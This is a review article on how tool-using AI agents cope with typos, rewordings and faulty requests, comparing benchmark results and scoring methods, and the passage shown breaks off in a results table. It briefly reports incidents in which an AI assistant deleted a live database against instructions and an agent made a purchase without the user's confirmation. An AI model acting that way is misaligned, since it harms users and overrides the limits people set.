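# Tool-using AI agents given noisy or misspelled user instructions

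## How does a user's mistake reach a tool call?

A tool-using AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained to produce text, operates other software for a person. The person types a request in ordinary language, and the model responds in prose and tool calls (also known as function calls), which are structured instructions to run a named program with given values. Such agents edit code, manage databases and handle customer requests, such as moving a hotel booking or returning an order.

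Users misspell words, swap digits, leave out dates and contradict themselves, but the programs behind the tools need exact values. The agent has to correct the mistake, ask the user about it or pass it on in the tool call.

### From request to reply

Suppose a hotel guest types "Please move booking HX4821 to Friday 19 June 2026." The hotel's developers have given the agent three tools: `find_booking`, `change_booking` and `cancel_booking`. The model receives a tool schema for each one, which briefly describes the tool's name, purpose and arguments. An argument is a value that a call passes to the tool, and the schema sets its type. The arguments for `change_booking` are a booking number, as text, and an arrival date, as year, month and day. Developers often write tool schemas in JSON, a text format for structured data (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025, *On the Robustness of Agentic Function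 Calling*). They place all the schemas in the model's prompt, the text the model works from.

The model reads the request and the schemas together and chooses a tool. It then fills in the arguments, a step known as slot filling. It copies HX4821 from the request, converts "Friday 19 June 2026" to 2026-06-19, and writes a call such as `change_booking(booking_id="HX4821", arrival="2026-06-19")`. The booking has not changed yet, because the model has only written text. Separate software, the dispatcher, looks up the tool's name in its list, passes it the values and runs it. The model reads the result or error message that the tool returns, then makes another call or replies to the guest.

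A mistake can become apparent at several points along this route. The model may recognise a misspelling on first reading. The dispatcher will find no match if the model calls a tool that does not exist, and a tool may reject a badly formed date or a booking number that is not in its records. If the agent calls `find_booking` before it changes anything, the record may show a stranger's name. The guest may also spot a wrong date in the reply, but only after the change has gone through.

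Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, describe the same loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice with incomplete information. The user's intention is part of a hidden state of the world. The agent receives only an observation, made up of the conversation, the schemas and the results of earlier calls. Each action consists of a tool name and a set of argument values. In this model, a typing error changes the observation but not the user's intention. To recover the intention, the agent has to rely on the rest of the observation, which for some errors contains nothing useful.

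### Five faulty versions of one request

The guest's request can vary or go wrong in five ways that matter for a tool call.

| Kind | What the guest types | What a correct agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Wording error | "Plese mvoe bookng HX4821 to Friday 19 June 2026" | Makes the same call as for the clean request |
| Value error | "Please move booking HX4812 to Friday 19 June 2026" | Looks the number up first; if no such booking exists, or it belongs to someone else, tells the guest and asks |
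| Missing information | "Please move booking HX4821" | Asks for the new date and changes nothing yet |
| Contradiction | "Please move booking HX4821 to Friday 20 June 2026" | Points out that 20 June is a Saturday and asks which day the guest wants |
| Harmless rewording | "Can I arrive on Friday 19 June 2026 instead? It's booking HX4821" | Makes the same call as for the original wording |

The wording error is the easy case because English is redundant. "Mvoe" almost certainly means "move", and the typo leaves every value the tool needs intact. Harmless rewordings are even easier for the agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) gives the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". An agent that handles the first and fails on the second would be of little use to the public.

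A booking number has no such redundancy, so if a guest swaps two digits and types HX4812 instead of HX4821, an agent can't detect the mistake from the instruction alone. It has to check the hotel's records or the guest's account, or ask the guest. If the guest has both bookings, even the records won't help, and an agent that works correctly may well move the wrong one. It could still lower the risk by reading the details back before it acts ("Do you mean your August stay in Leeds?").

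The contradiction in the table is a value error that the agent can detect because the guest gave both a weekday and a date. The two disagree, so the agent can tell that one is wrong, but not which one. If the guest had typed only "20 June", the agent would not have noticed the same mistake.

When a request leaves out details, a correct agent asks only for the ones it cannot find. The guest did not say how many nights to stay, but the existing booking has that number, so the agent can look it up or leave it unchanged. Only the guest knows the new date, so the agent has to ask for it.

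### What can go wrong with the call

An agent that mishandles one of these requests may pick the wrong tool, such as `cancel_booking` instead of `change_booking` for the hotel booking. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor report a milder case, in which an agent with several similar tools had to find Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League and fetched the entire league table. Wording can affect which tool the agent picks. In a bug report that Zhou and colleagues cite, the request "summarise the document" went to a search tool instead of the correct tool, and the developers fixed the problem by rewriting the tool descriptions.

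The agent may also invent a tool name, such as `modify_reservation`, that sounds right but is not on its list of available tools. Zhou and colleagues note that such a name often belongs to a related tool in another software library.

An argument in a tool call can be corrupted or invented. It is corrupted when the agent copies the user's mistake into the call or miscopies a correct value. It is invented when it has no basis in the conversation or the records. For example, a guest asks to move a booking without giving a date, and the agent moves it to 26 June. Inventing an argument is harder to excuse because the agent could have asked.

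The agent can also leave out an action the user asked for. It may reply without making a tool call, or carry out only half of a two-part request. If the reply sounds confident, the user may not find out for some time.

Finally, a model may ask the user a needless question. Zhou and colleagues give an example from a small model with 3 billion parameters. A user asked for an account balance and supplied the access token, a string of characters that identifies the account. The model made the right call. The testers then returned a message that the tool had timed out, and the model asked the user for the token "once more" instead of trying the call again. Such a question is harmless, but the user has lost time and still doesn't know the balance.

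### Why a chat answer survives a typo

Someone who asks a chatbot for a "spagetti carbonara" recipe will get one. Even if the reply repeats the misspelling, the cook will understand it, because people can usually tell what a misspelled word means.

A tool call goes to a program, and most programs compare text character by character. Zhou and colleagues cite a case in which no user had made a mistake. The description of a tool for searching computer logs gave "1h ago" as the default for a time argument, so agents sent "1h ago", but the tool's code accepted only "-1h", "now" or a standard timestamp. A human assistant would have treated "1h ago" and "-1h" as the same instruction.

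A tool call also takes effect at once, while a chat answer changes nothing until somebody acts on it. Rabanser and colleagues cite two incidents from 2025 in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database against instructions and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They do not trace either incident to a typing error, but both show how much harm a single wrong action can do.

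The best-documented example of a user's typo causing a failed tool call comes from LlamaIndex, a software framework for building agents. Someone reported it in 2023 as issue 7170 on the project's public bug tracker, and Zhou and colleagues cite it in their appendix of evidence from deployed systems. A user misspelled a name in a request, and the model copied the misspelling into the name of the tool it tried to call. No tool of that name existed, so the dispatcher crashed. Zhou and colleagues describe the same mechanism in their introduction and appendix but give different spellings. In the introduction, "occera_information" becomes "occrra_information", and in the appendix, "occrra" becomes "occcra".

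The model used the user's misspelling in the tool name even though the schema gave the correct spelling. This may have happened because the tool's name contained the very word the user had typed, so the model saw two spellings of it. The error is less likely with most tools, which have names like `change_booking` that users never type. One bug report cannot show how common the problem is.

An agent can also get a tool's name wrong when the user has made no mistake. On the LlamaIndex community site, a developer posting as Wyrine wrote that their agent, which had more than 30 tools, usually found the right one but sometimes "slightly mangles the name". The error trace in that post shows that the program stops because the framework can't find the name in its list and raises the error "Tool with name ... not found". A developer can send the error message back to the model to give it a chance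 to correct the name.

A user's mistake can cause a silent error, a wrong call that runs without any error message. If a hotel guest mistypes a booking number as HX4812 and that booking exists, the call runs because its tool name, date and booking number are all valid. Unless the hotel's system checks who owns the booking, the agent moves a stranger's stay to 19 June and reports success. Software that watches only for failures will miss the error.

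### How researchers test for these failures

Most of the evidence comes from comparing a clean request with a perturbed copy, which researchers have altered on purpose. In one pair from AgentRobustBench, the user gives the identifier rs6034464 and asks for the type of gene mutation. The perturbed copy contains "teh", "mutaiton" and "Polymorpism", but the identifier is unchanged, so the correct call stays the same. That call also includes the species, *Homo sapiens*, which neither version mentions, so an agent sometimes has to fill in a missing value to match the answer key.

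Researchers report the loss of accuracy in different ways. If an agent gets 80% of clean requests right and 72% of perturbed ones, its accuracy has fallen by 8 percentage points, or 10% in relative terms. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy on perturbed requests by accuracy on clean ones, which gives 0.9 here, and cap the result at 1.

Many tests use exact-match scoring, which marks a call correct only if its tool and values match a listed answer. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known example. Each BFCL item pairs a user's request with one or more function descriptions. One of the checks breaks the model's call into a syntax tree (function name, argument names and values) and compares these parts with the accepted answers, without running the function. BFCL also has items where the right response is to make no call,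 and longer tasks in which earlier calls change the state that later calls act on. Many studies of noisy requests perturb its single-request items.

The method is easy to run and repeatable, but it can be too strict. For one BFCL question about the weather in Miami, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that the answer key accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL" as the location, but an agent that wrote "Miami, FL" was marked wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' test, which consists of single requests, any reply without a readable call counts as an omitted call, so a sensible clarifying question scores the same as giving up. This does little harm when every request contains all the values the tool needs, but when a value is missing, it penalises the agent for correctly asking about it.

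To test how well an agent asks questions, researchers usually have a user simulator answer them. This is a second language model with written instructions about the identity and goals of the user it plays. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses one for customer service conversations in which the agent must follow a written company policy while it works with a database through its tools. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated user also has tools, such as a switch for the phone's airplane mode. Scores depend mainly on outcomes, such as whether the database ends up in the right state or the phone has service again, so an agent can ask questions or recover from a failed lookup without losing credit.

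The simulated customer also makes errors. Barres and colleagues found an error rate of 40% for the retail simulator, with critical errors at 12%. The rates were 16% and 6% in telecom, where the phone's simulated state constrains what the user can do and report. Some failed retail conversations may therefore result from the simulated customer's errors, so a low retail score is weaker evidence against the agent than it appears.

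## How much do ordinary typing errors lower accuracy?

AgentRobustBench provides the most direct measurement. A few typos in each request lowered the share of correct tool calls by an average of 7.7 percentage points across 21 models, according to the model-by-model results in Zhou and colleagues' appendix. Their headline figure for this kind of noise is lower, under 5 points, because it averages typos with three milder changes.

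### What AgentRobustBench tests

The benchmark has 199 clean requests from five older tests of tool use: 74 from API-Bank, 51 from ToolEyes, 32 from BFCL, and 21 each from RoTBench and ToolAlpaca. Many of the API-Bank items include an earlier conversation, so the model may have to collect the values it needs from several messages. The model chooses from four or five tools on average, which is easier than choosing from the dozens that some deployed agents have.

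Zhou and colleagues then altered the requests, or the tools around them, in 22 ways. Some changes did not suit some sources, which left 3,522 altered tests. The last column below shows the average of the losses they report for the 21 models.

| What changes | Types | Example | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request or the tool schemas ("observation") | 4 | Typos in the request | 2.7 points |
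| The list of tools ("action") | 6 | A second tool with the same name | 15.0 points |
| Names and advertised costs or speeds of tools ("reward") | 6 | A rival tool with "Fast" in its name | 40.8 points |
| The result of the first call ("transition") | 6 | A message that the tool timed out | 29.3 points |

Typos seem to do little harm compared with the 40.8 points in the third row, but that figure is partly due to the answer key. In one of those tests, the user asks for the capital of Brazil. The tool list contains both the original tool, `country_info.capital`, and a new one, `cou_info.cap`, but the key accepts only the new one. A model that calls the original tool scores zero, even though that choice seems sensible.

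Twenty of the 21 models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The other is o4-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI. Seventeen belong to Alibaba's Qwen family or were built from a Qwen model. Nearly all the open models ran at temperature 0, a setting at which a model always picks the most likely next piece of text, so chance has little effect on their answers.

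A program scores the replies, using different rules for each source. It looks for a tool call in any of several formats, then compares the call with the answer key. For API-Bank, the tool name must match exactly, and the program ignores capitalization when it compares text values. For ToolEyes, the rule concerns the tool name, so a misspelled value may well not count as an error.

### Where the typos came from

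A language model added the typos. Zhou and colleagues told it to make two to four mistakes per request of the kind people make when they type fast: hitting a neighbouring key, swapping, dropping or doubling letters, and common misspellings. The prompt forbade changes to numbers, dates, proper nouns and technical terms. They chose GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, because stronger models tended to correct the typos silently or refuse to add them. (Elsewhere in the paper they name GPT-5-mini as the main generator and GPT-4o-mini as the source of a supplementary batch.)

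The gene-mutation request described earlier has typos in three of its 14 words. One of them, "Polymorpism", misspells a technical term that the prompt should have protected, but this does no harm because the tool doesn't need that word. The agent is also unlikely to pick the wrong tool, because the only alternative lists collectable items in a game.

Other requests have more typos. "Pleas tell me teh definiton of teh word 'hello'" has typos in four of its nine words. A request for a landscape architect in Portland has five typos, one more than the prompt allowed, including "Lndscape" and "garden desgn". An agent may have to pass those words to a tool as search terms. If it copies the misspellings, it makes a value error, even though anyone reading the request would understand it.

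### The typo results alone

For LoopTool-8B, an open model trained for tool use, Zhou and colleagues report an average loss of 4.9 points under "observation", which hides how much typos lowered its accuracy. The model lost 13.1 points to typos, 2.5 to reworded requests, 1.5 to reworded tool descriptions and 2.5 to reworded argument descriptions. The last two changes affect text that a developer wrote, so they don't measure the effect of users' mistakes.

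The table below lists the typo results for all 21 models. Each of the 199 requests accounts for about half a percentage point of accuracy. The losses are net of requests that a model got right only after typos were added. A number followed by "B" in a model's name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Net loss of correct calls, out of 199 | Loss in points | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 13.1 | LoopTool-8B |
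| 21 | 10.6 | LoopTool-32B, Qwen3-14B |
| 20 | 10.1 | Qwen3-32B |
| 19 | 9.5 | Qwen3.5-9B |
| 18 | 9.0 | o4-mini |
| 17 | 8.5 | MUA-RL-32B, Qwen3-8B, ToolRL-DR-Mixed |
| 15 | 7.5 | MUA-RL-8B, ToolRL-Qwen2.5-1.5B, ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B, ToolRL-Llama3.2-3B, TL-CodeLLaMA-2 |
| 13 | 6.5 | MUA-RL-14B, SFT-Clean-4k-3B |
| 11 | 5.5 | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
| 10 | 5.0 | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B |
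| 8 | 4.0 | ToolRL-DR-Full |
| 6 | 3.0 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |

The models' average accuracy fell from 66.3% on clean requests to 58.6% on misspelled ones, a drop of 7.7 percentage points, or about 12% in relative terms. Together they made 322 fewer correct calls out of 4,179 attempts (21 × 199). Accuracy fell from 70.9% to 61.8% for o4-mini and from 71.4% to 58.3% for LoopTool-8B.

Zhou and colleagues trained the two ToolRL-DR models on altered requests, some with typos, so they are not typical. Without them, accuracy falls by an average of 7.9 points.

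### How certain the loss is

The evidence for any single model is weak. Zhou and colleagues give each drop a 95% interval of about 9 points either way, so the true loss for o4-mini could be between almost nothing and 18 points. By that standard, only five models show a loss clearly above zero: the two LoopTool models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-9B.

These intervals are probably too wide. Each model answered the same 199 requests with and without typos, but the intervals are about as wide as they would be for two unrelated sets of requests. For example, ToolRL-DR-Full's margins are 6.5 points on the clean score and 7.0 on the typo score. Combining them as independent errors gives √(6.5² + 7.0²) = 9.6 points, close to the published margin of 9.5. A paired comparison, which uses only the requests where the result changed, is usually more precise.

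Suppose that adding typos turns *b* of *n* requests from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right. The 95% margin of error on the drop in accuracy is then roughly 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*. The published tables give only the net loss, *b* − *c*, which has a median of 15. If a model lost 25 requests and gained 10, its drop would be 7.5 points, plus or minus 5.7. With the same net loss, the interval would reach zero if the result changed, in either direction, on about 60 of the 199 requests.

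That much change seems unlikely, although some answers change even without typos. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, studied typing errors in ordinary question answering. When they ran each clean question twice, 7.5% of the answers flipped between right and wrong because of small technical differences between runs. At that rate, about 15 of 199 results would flip. These flips go both ways, so they add noise without steadily lowering accuracy.

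The stronger evidence is that all 21 models got worse. If each model were independently as likely to improve as to decline, the chance of 21 declines would be about one in two million. But the results are not independent, because the models all answered the same requests with the same typos, and most share an ancestor. One badly garbled request could therefore make many of them fail. As a result, averaging the results removes much less uncertainty than averaging 21 independent experiments would.

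It is reasonable to conclude that typos at this density make models of this kind less accurate at single tool calls. The size of the loss is less certain. If the paired margin above is realistic, a loss of anywhere from about 2 to 13 points would fit the data. The results are a poor basis for ranking models by typo tolerance, because a model can lose only requests that it had right to begin with. LoopTool-8B lost 20 more requests than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but it also started with 39 more right.

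### Did the typos change what users asked for?

A typo test is fair only if the misspelled request still means the same thing as the original. To check this, Zhou and colleagues randomly selected 50 pairs of clean and misspelled requests and had another language model rate each pair from 1 (the intent is broken) to 5 (the intent and information are identical). The average rating was 4.94, and no pair scored below 3.

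The pair that scored 3 is about a hospital appointment and comes from API-Bank. The typo generator had changed the patient's name to "Jonh" and the doctor's to "Dr. Smmith", although its prompt prohibited changing proper nouns. The judge noted that the intent was the same but that the names in the tool call were now ambiguous. If an agent copied "Jonh" into the call, the call would not match the clean answer.

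One pair in 50 suggests about four such requests among the 199, far fewer than the typical net loss of 15. But with so small a sample, the true number could be as high as about 20. The judge may also have missed some cases, because it was rating whether the meaning survived. It correctly gave the landscape architect request a 5 on that scale, but "garden desgn" might fail a character-by-character comparison.

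Some of the 7.7-point drop therefore comes from damaged values, and wording errors alone probably lower accuracy by less. Someone could separate the two effects by sorting the 199 misspelled requests by whether a typo touches a word the tool needs. Zhou and colleagues have released the data, so this would not require a new experiment.

### What the agents did wrong

The typo scores do not show whether agents picked the wrong tool, copied a misspelling into an argument or called no tool. Zhou and colleagues count these outcomes only for the tests in which a tool returns an error. They describe copying a corrupted argument as the typical error for altered wording, but give no count.

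Their one worked example of an "observation" failure involves no typo either. A user asks for a meeting with all the employees at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, who are not travelling. The only real tool available lists the members of an organisation, and the expected call is `OrganizationMembers(organization="Tencent")`. The model, ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B, made this call when given the original tool description. When given the same request with a reworded description, it instead replied in text that the tool could not filter people by travel.

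That reply scored zero because it contained no tool call. By the same rule, an agent that saw "Dr. Smmith" and asked for the correct spelling would get no credit, while one that guessed "Dr. Smith" could get full marks. Most of the typos leave the request clear, so the rule probably distorts the average only slightly. It could affect a cautious model more, since that model might lose points by asking about the few names that are in doubt.

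Zhou and colleagues also tested whether typos make other problems worse. They gave ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B a misleading set of tools, with and without a typo, and its accuracy was 6.9% in both cases. This is weak evidence that the two problems do not compound, because accuracy with the misleading tools alone was already too low to fall much further.

### Other tests leave the spelling alone

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) reports a loss of similar size, but its altered requests contain no misspellings. The benchmark has 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. An agent might have to book a meeting or find the cheapest flight from London to Paris. A program checks the final state of the calendar or booking system, so the agent can take any steps that produce the right outcome.

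Gupta altered the requests at two levels. The lighter level used synonyms, changed date formats and reordered the user's conditions. The heavier level added irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections in which the user changes an instruction partway through. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o in two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion also has the agent review its failures. Each combination of model and design ran every task once with deliberate faults in the tools and once without, for 160 runs per model at each level.

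Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% on the original requests to 88.1% on the more heavily altered ones. That drop of 8.8 points means 14 more failures in 160 runs. GPT-4o's rate fell from 95.0% to 88.8%, or 10 more failures. With Gemini, the simpler ReAct design did slightly better than Reflexion on the more heavily altered requests (90.0% against 86.3%), but the gap is three runs out of 80.

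Half of these runs also had tool faults like time-outs and incomplete results, so the figures do not isolate the effect of wording. Some of the failures Gupta describes have little to do with the user's wording, such as travel agents leaving out payment details and support agents closing tickets they should have passed to a senior colleague. With only 20 tasks, a couple of difficult ones can account for much of the loss. The 8.8 points therefore can't serve as a second measurement of how much typos lower accuracy.

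Several other benchmarks of noisy requests also don't test misspellings separately. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) removed a value from the request, replaced it with a complicated description or added confusing information. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) made requests indirect, incomplete, distracting or contradictory. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) removed, added or falsified information in longer professional tasks.

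Researchers may have skipped typos because they expected models to handle them, and because missing and false information raises harder questions about what an agent should do. As a result, the evidence on misspelled tool requests mostly comes from one set of 199 requests, with typos from one generator.

### Typos in ordinary questions

Studies of ordinary questions give some idea of how the number and type of typos affect accuracy. Hu and colleagues tested five open models, without tools, on arithmetic, programming and multiple-choice questions. They added typos like those people make on a standard English keyboard, but left numbers intact so that the right answer stayed the same.

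The average cost of a typing error in this study was about 3% of a model's accuracy, in relative terms. It varied with the type of slip:

| Typing error | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random wrong letter (for comparison) | 5.9% |
| A neighbouring key instead of the right one | 5.0% |
| Two adjacent letters swapped | 2.8% |
| An extra key hit along with the right one | 2.1% |
| A letter doubled | 1.4% |
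| A space left out | 0.9% |

The four errors that lower accuracy least leave every original letter in the text. This fits with how language models process text, which they split into tokens that are often whole words or common parts of words. According to *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), one wrong character can break a familiar word into rare fragments. Hu and colleagues counted how many of a question's original tokens survived each kind of change, including changes that imitate dictated speech. Accuracy fell less when more tokens survived, with a correlation of 0.79.

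Accuracy in these tests stayed flat until about 12% of the words had an error, then dropped quickly. When every word had one, scores on a set of school arithmetic problems fell by 30 to 40 points. Errors did more harm when they were concentrated in fewer words. Three errors in each of 20% of the words lowered accuracy about twice as much as one error in each of 50%. A reader can often work out a word with one wrong letter from the words around it, but three wrong letters may make it unrecognisable.

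Many of the short requests in AgentRobustBench are well above the 12% mark. The gene-mutation request has typos in 21% of its words, the landscape architect request in 31% and the "hello" request in 44%. One typo in a 14-word request is a rate of 7%. If tool calls follow the same pattern, a single typo would usually lower accuracy by much less than the 7.7-point average. In the API-Bank items with long transcripts, by contrast, the two to four typos make up a small share of the text. Zhou and colleagues used only one level of typos, so their results cannot show the typo rate at which tool-call accuracy starts to fall.

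The relative loss in accuracy in AgentRobustBench, about 12%, is several times the 3% that Hu and colleagues found. AgentRobustBench's denser typos could explain part of the gap, as could its damage to names and search terms, which must be exact in a tool call. The comparison is rough because the two studies share almost no models or tasks.

Typos also lowered scores in a broader test of 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) describes the test, which used a program that imitates typing errors on different languages' keyboard layouts. Adding more worked examples to the prompt did not make the models more tolerant of typos.

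Letting a model reason before it answers may help more. Hu and colleagues found that this recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to typing errors. AgentRobustBench ran the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off, so they might do better in normal use. But o4-mini, a reasoning model, still lost 9.0 points. It dates from April 2025, and the commercial models on sale at the end of 2026 are several generations newer. Xu and colleagues tested two more recent models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, on faulty information, but didn't measure how either handles misspelled words.

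## Does rewording a request change what the agent does?

Rewording a request usually doesn't change what the agent does, as long as the new wording still says plainly what the user wants and keeps the same names, dates and numbers. In AgentRobustBench, rewording of this kind lowered accuracy by an average of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for typos. In other tests, accuracy fell by up to 22 points. Part of that drop comes from scoring errors, where a correct value is marked wrong because its form differs from the answer key. The rest seems to be real, as agents more often leave out part of the work when a request is very formal or only hints at what the user wants.

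### A 14-point drop on reworded requests

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor took 200 single requests from BFCL and had an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, reword each one without changing its meaning. In one pair, "a property costing $200,000 with an annual depreciation rate of 3%" became "a $200,000 asset which loses 3 percent of its worth each year". One of the two researchers read 50 pairs and found no changes in meaning or values.

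They then gave nine models both versions, with the same tools, and used exact-match scoring.

| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 84.5% | 7.0 | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5% | 85.0% | 12.5 | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5% | 83.5% | 13.0 | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5% | 82.5% | 14.0 | 14.5% |
| o1-mini | 90.5% | 77.0% | 13.5 | 14.9% |
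| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5% | 78.5% | 16.0 | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5% | 76.5% | 16.0 | 17.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92.5% | 76.5% | 16.0 | 17.3% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5% | 77.0% | 17.5 | 18.5% |

The row for Claude 3.5 Haiku may contain a copying error. Its scores are identical to GPT-4o mini's, and the published relative loss of 11% doesn't match them. Leaving the row out only changes the average loss from 13.9 points to 13.7.

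Every model did worse on reworded requests, and the average loss was nearly twice the loss from typos in AgentRobustBench. Fluent paraphrases seem unlikely to confuse agents more than misspellings do, so the errors need a closer look.

### Why "Miami, FL" counts as an error

The Miami weather question mentioned earlier shows how this happens. The original request says "Miami,Florida", and the reworded one says "Miami,FL", so agents passed "Miami, FL". It is the same city, but the answer key lists only "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL".

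The list is too lenient as well as too strict. It accepts "FL", which stands for the entire state, so a call that leaves out the city would pass.

Many of the rewordings changed the form of a name in this way. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor traced 70 to 90% of the errors to mismatched argument values, and concluded that the scoring, not the agents, caused most of the failures. The count only partly supports that conclusion, because a mismatched value can be a harmless variant like "Miami, FL" or a real mistake like the wrong city, and they give no separate figures.

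Still, if mismatched values account for 70 to 90% of the 13.9-point loss, all other errors together account for only about 1.4 to 4.2 points.

Whether "Miami, FL" would work in practice depends on the weather service. Some tools accept only certain formats, like the log-search tool that rejected "1h ago". Exact matching is fair when the list of answers matches what the real tool accepts. But this part of BFCL never runs the function, so the list contains only the forms its writers thought of.

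### Other ways to score a value

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest comparing values by meaning instead of character by character, and they point to earlier work that also used a language model as a judge. Testers could also write longer answer lists or run the call and check the result. All four methods could accept "Miami, FL", but each can lead to other errors.

| Method | Why "Miami, FL" passes | How the method can err |
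|---|---|---|
| Longer answer list | Someone adds it to the list | It rejects the next form nobody thought of, and a loose entry such as "FL" lets a vague call pass |
| Similarity matching | It is close in meaning to "Miami, Florida" | It may accept HX4812 in place of HX4821 |
| Model as judge | The judge recognises the city | It may accept a format that the tool would refuse, or reject a good answer |
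| Running the call | The tool returns Miami's forecast | It needs a working copy of the tool, and a wrong call can produce the right result by luck |

Similarity matching usually converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning. A program then measures how close the two embeddings are and accepts the value if their similarity passes a set threshold. This suits place names and search terms, but it works poorly for booking numbers, which have no meaning to compare, and for dates, because 19 June and 20 June are close in meaning but lead to different bookings. A sensible scorer would convert identifiers, dates and amounts to a standard format and still require an exact match.

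Grading errors can look like effects of rewording. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade a model's answers to questions about emails. They examined 44 answers that had apparently gone from right to wrong because of a rewording, and found that nine of these cases were due to a faulty reference answer or an overly strict judge.

Running the call helps only if testers have the correct outcome to compare with the result. Rabanser and colleagues used the airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. τ-bench scores agents by the final state of a database. They dropped 24 of the 50 tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them, such as wrong expected results and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was clearly higher on the remaining 26.

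### Rewording that leaves the values alone

AgentRobustBench includes a rewording test that avoids the Miami problem. Zhou and colleagues told the model that wrote the paraphrases not to change locations, names, numbers, dates or other specific entities. For example, "Find the type of gene mutation" became "Identify the kind of gene mutation", and the identifier stayed the same.

Their judge gave all 50 pairs it checked the top rating for equivalence. In one of them, "What day is it today?" had become "What is the date today?" A person might expect "Friday" in reply to the first and "19 June" in reply to the second, but both questions need the same tool call.

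Across the 21 models, rewording led to 88 fewer correct calls out of 4,179, an average loss of 2.1 points. Sixteen models lost between 0.5 and 3.5 points, one stayed level and two improved slightly. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, one of the smallest models, lost 5.0 points.

The outlier is o4-mini, which lost 8.5 points. The published interval for that loss runs from almost 18 points to a small gain, but it is probably too wide, as with the typo results. The model lost nearly as much to rewording as to typos (9.0 points). Rewording the tool descriptions raised its accuracy by 1.0 point, and rewording the argument descriptions lowered it by 3.0. These results suggest that o4-mini is sensitive to how the user phrases a request, but one set of answers is too little to be sure. Because o4-mini was the only commercial model in the test, the small average loss may not apply to the models that most companies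 use.

The difference between the two studies fits the idea that exact-match scoring caused most of the larger loss.

| | Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Names and places | Could change form | Had to stay the same |
| Requests | 200, all from BFCL | 199, of which 32 are from BFCL |
| Models | Nine, mostly large and general-purpose | 21, mostly small, many trained for tool use |
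| Average accuracy on the original wording | 94.1% | 66.3% |
| Average loss | 13.9 points | 2.1 points |

The 2.1 points also fall within the 1.4 to 4.2 points left over for other errors in the BFCL test. But the studies differ in more than their treatment of names. AgentRobustBench scores some of its sources more loosely, and many of its requests are part of a longer conversation. Its models also answered fewer requests correctly to begin with, but this explains only a little of the difference, because the same relative loss would have lowered their scores by about 10 points.

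A cleaner test would reword each BFCL request twice, once keeping the names unchanged and once letting them change, and score both versions with the same answer key. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor have released their reworded requests, so only half of that work remains.

### Hints and formal requests

The paraphrases so far are plain requests, but people also hint, ramble and write formally. Chen and colleagues tested how email assistants handle such variation by rewriting each request in ten styles: direct and indirect, formal and casual, concise and verbose, calm and emotional, grammatical and ungrammatical.

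The hotel guest might make the request indirectly ("I'm on booking HX4821, but I can't get there until Friday 19 June 2026") or formally ("Would you be able to move booking HX4821 to Friday 19 June 2026?").

GPT-5.4-mini wrote the variants, and each had to pass a series of checks. A program confirmed that every number and protected detail was preserved. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the variant made exactly the same request and had the intended style. For most of the more pronounced styles, it also judged whether a real person might have typed the message. Two of the researchers labelled 120 variants and agreed in every case on whether the intent was intact.

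They used the variants in three tests:

- EnronQA has 400 questions about people's email archives. A search program finds five emails, and the model answers from them.
- ToolTalk has 50 conversations with 194 user messages and 28 tools. A conversation succeeds only if the agent makes every required call and takes no incorrect action. The testers restore the correct history before each turn, so one mistake can't cause the next.
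- WorkBench has 90 email tasks and 26 tools. A task succeeds only if the agent's calls leave the simulated workplace in the expected state.

The table shows, in percentage points, how six of the styles changed the success rate of the main model, GPT-5.6-terra. An asterisk marks changes that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Style | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
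| *Success rate with the original wording* | *92.8%* | *52.7%* | *90.7%* |
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Verbose | −3.0* | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Emotional | +0.5 | −8.7 | −8.5* |
| Ungrammatical | −1.8 | −9.3* | −4.1 |

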